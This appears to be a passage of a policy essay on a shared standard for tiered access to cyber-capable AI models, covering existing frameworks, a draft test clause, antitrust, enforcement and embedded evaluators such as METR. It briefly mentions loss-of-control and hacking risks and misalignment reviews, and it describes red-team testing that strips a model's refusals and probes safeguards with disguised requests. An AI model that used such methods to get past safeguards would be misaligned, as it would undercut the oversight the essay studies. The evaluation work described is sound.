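The rules for changing a standard should make it easier to tighten than to loosen. The body that maintains the standard could strengthen a safeguard immediately after an incident, but have to publish its reasons and give notice before weakening one.

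### What the existing candidates require

| Candidate | Required before release | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, a judgement that the risks are acceptable, and a report on the model | Where to set the tiers |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | A published framework that explains the company's thresholds | The thresholds themselves |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside assessment and a board committee | Tests, pass marks, release decisions and users |
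| Frontier Model Forum | No release rule that OpenAI or Microsoft commits to in its framework | Whether to follow its advice |

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. METR quotes the Code as requiring signatories to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These tiers are levels of danger in a model, not groups of users.

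The Code therefore gives thresholds a common form, but companies can set them at different levels. The common form is still useful because outsiders can compare measurable thresholds. It does little to restrain the careless seller in the example above, who could set a high threshold and still comply.

The White House Accord is broader and vaguer. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump on 29 September, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which both have policies in METR's comparison, did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and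 chemical threats", and make sure the models don't hack systems in unintended ways.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. A company could set up all four layers of control and still sell an exploit-writing model to everyone, as long as the model behaved as the company intended. The most promising part for tiered release is the commitment to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", since those meetings could produce the missing tests and pass marks.

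The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could also host this work. Microsoft promises in its policy to contribute to best practice through the Forum, and OpenAI takes the Forum's feedback into account "where appropriate". OpenAI also draws on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both cover AI risk management in general, and no standards body appears to have published rules for deciding who should get a permissive version of a model.

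### How OpenAI fits its policy to the law

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, translating its own policy into legal terms to cover both California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
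| Size of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Cyber levels | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words, with a lower Tier 1 |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Included, but "exploratory" |

The legal definition includes much smaller disasters. The law changed which harms OpenAI says it guards against, but OpenAI hardly changed the cyber thresholds at which its protections begin. Tier 3 has the same wording as Critical, and Tier 2 repeats the main conditions for High and adds that the model gives "small organizations" a substantial boost. A model that could help a gang cause $1 billion of damage might still fall short of Tier 2.

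The EU Code had a clearer effect on manipulation, because it restored a risk similar to the one OpenAI had dropped. But OpenAI gives no measurable tiers for this risk and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement of measurable tiers for each risk.

A shared standard could also borrow the framework's rules on reporting and change. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the EU safety report on its most capable models. This does not apply if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It promises to report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, but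 it does not promise to warn other developers and sets no rules for vetted users.

### A model clause for one cyber tier

The draft clause below covers the tier that lets users carry out authorised attacks. Its numbers are examples, and "the body" means whoever runs the standard.

1. Test: the developer removes the model's refusals and runs it 100 times on each of three simulated networks that the body has chosen, with a fixed token budget.
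2. Pass mark: the model is exempt from the rest of the clause only if the 95% upper bound on its average success rate is below 1%.
3. Safeguards: the public version blocks requests for working attacks, and outside testers get none from 300 disguised requests. The developer keeps restricted users' traffic for 30 days, without exemptions.
4. Users: any person or organisation may apply. They must prove their identity, use phishing-resistant sign-in and show the owner's written permission for each target. Someone outside the company hears appeals.
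5. Review: the body reviews the clause every six months, or within 30 days if an open-weight model exceeds the limit in part 2.

With 300 runs, a model is exempt only if every run fails. Even then, its success rate on any one of the networks could be as high as 3%.

Anthropic's current rules conflict with part 3 because the company exempts some customers from data retention. Its published tests of Fable 5.1 would also leave room for dispute about the 300 requests. Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions are too few, and the clause would have to state whether an exploit counts if the tester also used a weaker model, as Trajectory Labs did.

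OpenAI would have to give up its right to adjust safeguards in response to a rival, at least below the minimum in part 3. Its High threshold might also conflict with part 2, because it refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and to useful flaws. A model that could take over only a badly defended network might therefore trigger the clause without reaching High. The body could avoid this by choosing networks with realistic defences.

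Both companies' practices conflict with part 4. They normally keep individuals in their lowest cyber tier, rely largely on the applicant's word that they have permission, and offer no independent appeals. Requiring written permission would be the hardest change, because testers often find new targets during a job. The clause could allow one letter that covers a whole network, or the published rules of a bug bounty, to count as written permission.

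### Who should write it

Toh and Jain compare three options for who should assign tiers, and a shared standard raises the same choice. Companies can act quickly, but nobody verifies their work. Regulators have authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body in each country, plus an international one that would do for access tiers what the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

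The IETF is a useful model for drafting a standard, but the comparison is misleading about incentives. Companies have a strong reason to follow internet protocols because their products otherwise wouldn't work with anyone else's, whereas a developer that ignores an access tier gains customers. An independent body could write a good standard, but it would need a regulator, insurers or large buyers to give developers a reason to follow it.

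Established companies could also write a standard that suits them. They know the most about the models and can pay for staff to attend every meeting, and each will prefer thresholds that its own products already meet. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories have objected to the secrecy of the federal review framework.

The drafting can limit this advantage. Duties should depend on what a model can do, so that a small developer with a weak model has none. The body should own the test networks and lend them out, because few new companies could build their own. It should publish drafts and give seats to small developers, open-source maintainers and defenders such as hospitals. Companies would still supply the technical evidence, but should not have the final vote on a pass mark that decides whether their own models can be sold.

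### What competitors may agree on

Competition law limits what these companies can discuss. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint commitment to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A joint release date raises the same problem because it stops one company from launching early to win customers. Agreeing on who gets access is also risky, since competitors would be dividing up customers or jointly refusing to serve someone.

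Four subscribers to AI services tested this argument within a week of Amodei's September essay on slowing down. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) and Google, claiming that the companies' leaders had publicly agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. A court may find that public statements of support fall short of an agreement, but a written standard would leave no doubt that one exists, so its contents matter more.

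Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the American competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. According to the article, it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities or release timing.

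The table applies that distinction to tiered release. The middle two rows are the least certain.

| Exchange between developers | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak and how to block it | Low | Close to the sharing covered in 2014 |
| A common test, with each company deciding alone what to do about the result | Fairly low | Leaves release decisions independent |
| Minimum safeguards for a tier | Moderate | Could raise costs for smaller rivals or limit what customers can buy |
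| Details of accounts caught attacking others | Moderate | Technical evidence helps defenders, but a shared blacklist is a joint refusal to serve |
| Planned release dates or unreleased capabilities | High | Reveals business plans and output |
| A joint list of approved customers, or prices for them | High | Removes competition for those customers |

For this reason, the model clause above sets a pass mark but no release date. A rule that every developer must wait 90 days before a general release would give defenders time, but it would also be an agreement on timing. A pass mark can delay a release just as long, but each developer can work at its own speed and compete to reach it first. In Mondaq's article, lawyers similarly advise defining the collaboration narrowly, keeping decisions independent and checking whether the rules shut anyone out.

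AI companies and officials disagree about whether the companies need more protection from antitrust law. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from new rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

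For tiered release, the sceptics of an antitrust exemption have the better case. Most of a shared standard consists of tests, safeguards and warnings, which companies can probably work on together under existing law. An exemption wide enough to let them agree on release dates and customers would remove the protection that users most need if a few companies control access. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety. The department's current antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

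Developers could submit a draft standard to the Justice Department's business-review process, in which officials say whether they expect to challenge a plan. This would give developers some certainty, but customers could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

US approval would not settle the matter in Europe either. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports an EU official's view that regulators can pursue collusion through pricing software without proving a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough. Using a neutral intermediary does not necessarily remove the legal risk. In February 2026, Britain's competition authority began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. A standards body may need to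 know when each model will be ready for testing, but it should keep those dates from the other developers.

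## Enforcing a shared standard

A developer that has signed a shared standard may still break it when a rival is about to launch. Preventing this requires someone who can detect a breach, someone with the authority to judge it, and consequences that outweigh what the developer gains from the breach.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose two companies have each promised to hold back a model until it passes the standard's tests. The table gives invented payoffs, with company A's first.

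| | B holds back | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

As with the two sellers of hacking models, each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Releasing early earns a company one extra point whether the other company follows the standard (4 instead of 3) or also releases early (2 instead of 1). Both therefore release early and get 2 points each, when they would have got 3 each if both had followed the standard.

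A penalty changes the decision once its expected cost, which is its size times the chance of having to pay it, exceeds 1. Doubling the chance of detection therefore does as much as doubling the penalty. If a regulator detects one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4, the full gain from cheating successfully. If the regulator can prove only half of those breaches, the penalty must exceed 8.

Breaches are much easier to detect in a public model than in restricted tiers or internal use. Anyone with a subscription can send test requests to a public model and see whether its safeguards block them, but outsiders can't see who has the permissive version or what a model does on the company's own servers during training. Rules about restricted tiers and internal use therefore need inspectors inside the company or much larger fines.

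Developers face this choice with every new model, whereas the example treats it as a single event. Suppose each company keeps its promise until it catches the other cheating, and then never holds back again. Cheating gains a company one point now and loses it one point in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before it. If the other company notices only one breach in four, that threshold rises to 80%. A company that expects to compete for decades could meet this condition, but one that thinks the next model will decide the race probably would not.

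Developers can also benefit from a reputation for restraint. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Investors at least did not punish Anthropic for delaying its next model. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the announcement, according to the AP story carried by WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and because Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) places the essay on Monday night, after the day's trading would have ended.

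A foreign rival that ignores the standard makes restraint less valuable for everyone else. If it takes enough customers from A and B while they wait, holding back together could leave each with less than the 2 it gets when both release early. A government can set conditions for any company that sells in its market, so a law can cover some of these rivals, but not those that sell only elsewhere or publish their weights from abroad.

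### A promise Anthropic dropped

Under this pressure, Anthropic dropped a voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy but not in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

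In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic refused to be the company that gets 1 while its rival gets 4. This reasoning is sound if rivals would carry on, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also faced no penalty for dropping the pledge, because it had written the policy and could rewrite it.

Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same, so voluntary restraint is possible, but the company chose the length of the delay itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, says Amodei presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

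Even a company that keeps its promise may be a poor judge of whether it has done so. The scaling policy includes an early-warning threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading a second METR report, on Anthropic's pace of development. She thought "dramatic acceleration" had already happened, as thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

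Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided it did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls this decision indefensible given METR's figures. That is a little too strong, because METR's estimate is for a newer internal model and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of that model's predecessor, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. The more serious problem is that the threshold is vague enough for informed people to disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic's reading is the one that counts. A regulator would have trouble fining anyone under such a rule.

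### Laws and fines

Three laws and one voluntary agreement now cover parts of what a shared standard would require. The table leaves out the June executive order, which sets up a voluntary review.

| Instrument | Main duties | Who inspects | Largest penalty | Date | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce the risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 | Risk management, and release if the Commission restricts or recalls a model |
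| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents | A state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Mostly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | Mostly disclosure |
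| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside assessment and a board committee | An evaluator that the company hires | None | 29 September 2026 | Audit, voluntarily |

The EU's fines are much larger than the American ones. For a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is about ten minutes' revenue, while the EU's is $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Even the EU fine may be too small to deter violations by itself. If the chance of detection is one in four, the expected fine is less than three days' revenue, and releasing a popular model a month early could earn more than that.

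The Commission's other powers may therefore deter developers more than the fine does. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recalling a hosted model stops the company from earning any more from the breach.

SB 53 can give a company's own promises some legal force, although it does not set rules for when a model may be released. The law penalises large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks. In the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. If OpenAI released such a model without those measures, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken the law.

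Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely. OpenAI, for example, decides what counts as acceptable, so the attorney general would have to show that the company had contradicted its own assessment. A company can also keep its stricter rules in a separate document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A shared standard would avoid this if the law required companies to follow the common text instead of their own.

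New York's law is similar to California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers had to begin registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Neither state checks models before release, so both rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the press to learn of problems, which is a weak way to detect a developer that has quietly loosened its vetting.

Two California bills from 2025 tried to improve the auditing of AI. The original version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made careless work riskier for AI auditors by requiring them to enrol with the state and letting people report them for misconduct.

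A legal defence is a strong reward for certification, but it could remove the threat of lawsuits, a penalty that already works. If a certified model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital may want to sue a developer that ignored warnings after certification. Amodei argues that merely complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Lower insurance premiums would be a safer reward because the hospital could still sue.

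The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it adds no new regulatory requirements, although Trump has called it "morally binding". It may still help by making outside evaluation normal. A company that signed and then refused evaluators would at least have to explain why.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to systems that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. Embedding helps most with internal breaches, which outsiders are least likely to detect.

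Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators:

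| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge this publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Evaluators have the least freedom to publish at the first level, where it matters most. If SecureBio found a serious fault in Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons, Anthropic could refuse to let it tell the public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. A better rule would let every evaluator publish its overall conclusion from the start and require the developer's approval only for technical details.

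Evaluators had to bargain for these rights. Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised something similar. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, published in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

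OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November. Under one of them, Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. The terms, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's account of a breach that left no records, although Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

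#### What METR has found so far

METR's early reviews show how much the terms of access affect what the public learns. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a later, much deeper study, METR saw extensive internal data and could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

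That study took 11 weeks and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, based on benchmark scores that have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but the size of the gap is a good reason for evaluators to measure results instead of relying on employees' estimates.

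Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is good, because helping others go faster would add to the risk METR was studying, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator. The law could let evaluators give the full report to an agency in confidence and publish the redacted version.

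McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded programme, so it is only an early indication of what embedded evaluators will find.

#### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even an honest evaluator that hopes to be invited back might soften its wording without noticing.

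Choosing the evaluator also lets a company look for a lenient one. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a company with a flawed model privately tries three evaluators, there is a 49% chance that at least one will miss the flaw. In June, Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the developer and that a system of ratings and assignments prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic could already adopt part of this by letting an outside body choose its next evaluator.

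A shared standard also needs evaluators who can compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This is the closest precedent for enforcing one standard across competitors, because the same assessors studied all four companies over the same month. The companies have reason to fear that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival, and one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That seems reasonable for individual staff, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent the comparison that a shared standard needs. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

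### Proposals for a federal law

Embedded evaluators can report a breach, but only a government can fine a company that has not agreed to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed federal rules within eight days of each other in mid-2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal covered pre-emption, under which federal law would override state laws, in much more detail than thresholds, measurement methods or assessors. Congress could therefore remove the state penalties before anyone had built a system to replace them.

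Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" pre-emption of state law that would leave states free to regulate subjects such as child safety. Under the proposal, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The government could fine them for false statements and block risky models.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further. He wants a law for frontier companies built on five principles, which Diario TI explains:

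1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, much as banks admit supervisors.
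4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth principles would create an authority that can stop a release, which the American laws lack. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and suggests letting an agency such as CAISI set them. CAISI is a small testing centre and would need far more money and staff before it could overrule a company that earns billions.

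The fourth principle would require a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which could slow development considerably. METR reported that Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. If each had been capable enough to trigger a 90-day wait, the next would probably have finished training before the previous one could be used for capability research. The law would also have to define "much more capable", or companies could release many small improvements and never trigger the wait.

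#### Regulatory capture

Established companies could shape a law to suit themselves, just as they could a shared standard. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, makes this objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. He argues that the essay discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it, and that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies keep others out.

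Amodei would exempt smaller developers, but this only partly answers Le Pogam, because a successful start-up would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival. Revenue limits have a similar problem. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether a $500 million annual limit spares them the cost of complying.

Still, some of Amodei's proposals are odd for a company that only wants protection, since he would let states exceed the federal minimum and leave companies open to lawsuits. Le Pogam's warning about officials is stronger, because the June order against Fable showed how badly an agency can use this kind of power. A law would therefore need the published tests and appeals that the order lacked.

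#### Rivals at home and abroad

Freedom Bunker also mocks the idea that China would accept a speed limit. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If every wait delayed American developers by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres, which could protect some of the lead. But the objection is strong if a law sets long waits and leaves those controls weak.

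Competition between American companies is a reason for a federal law. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. Anthropic can't make Google wait, but a federal law would apply to both companies and remove the advantage of going first.

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams. A ban would still be hard to enforce, because someone would have to decide which models count and detect a company that trained one in secret.

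According to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Unless Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans support a bill, the main legal penalties for American developers in 2027 will come from the EU and US states.
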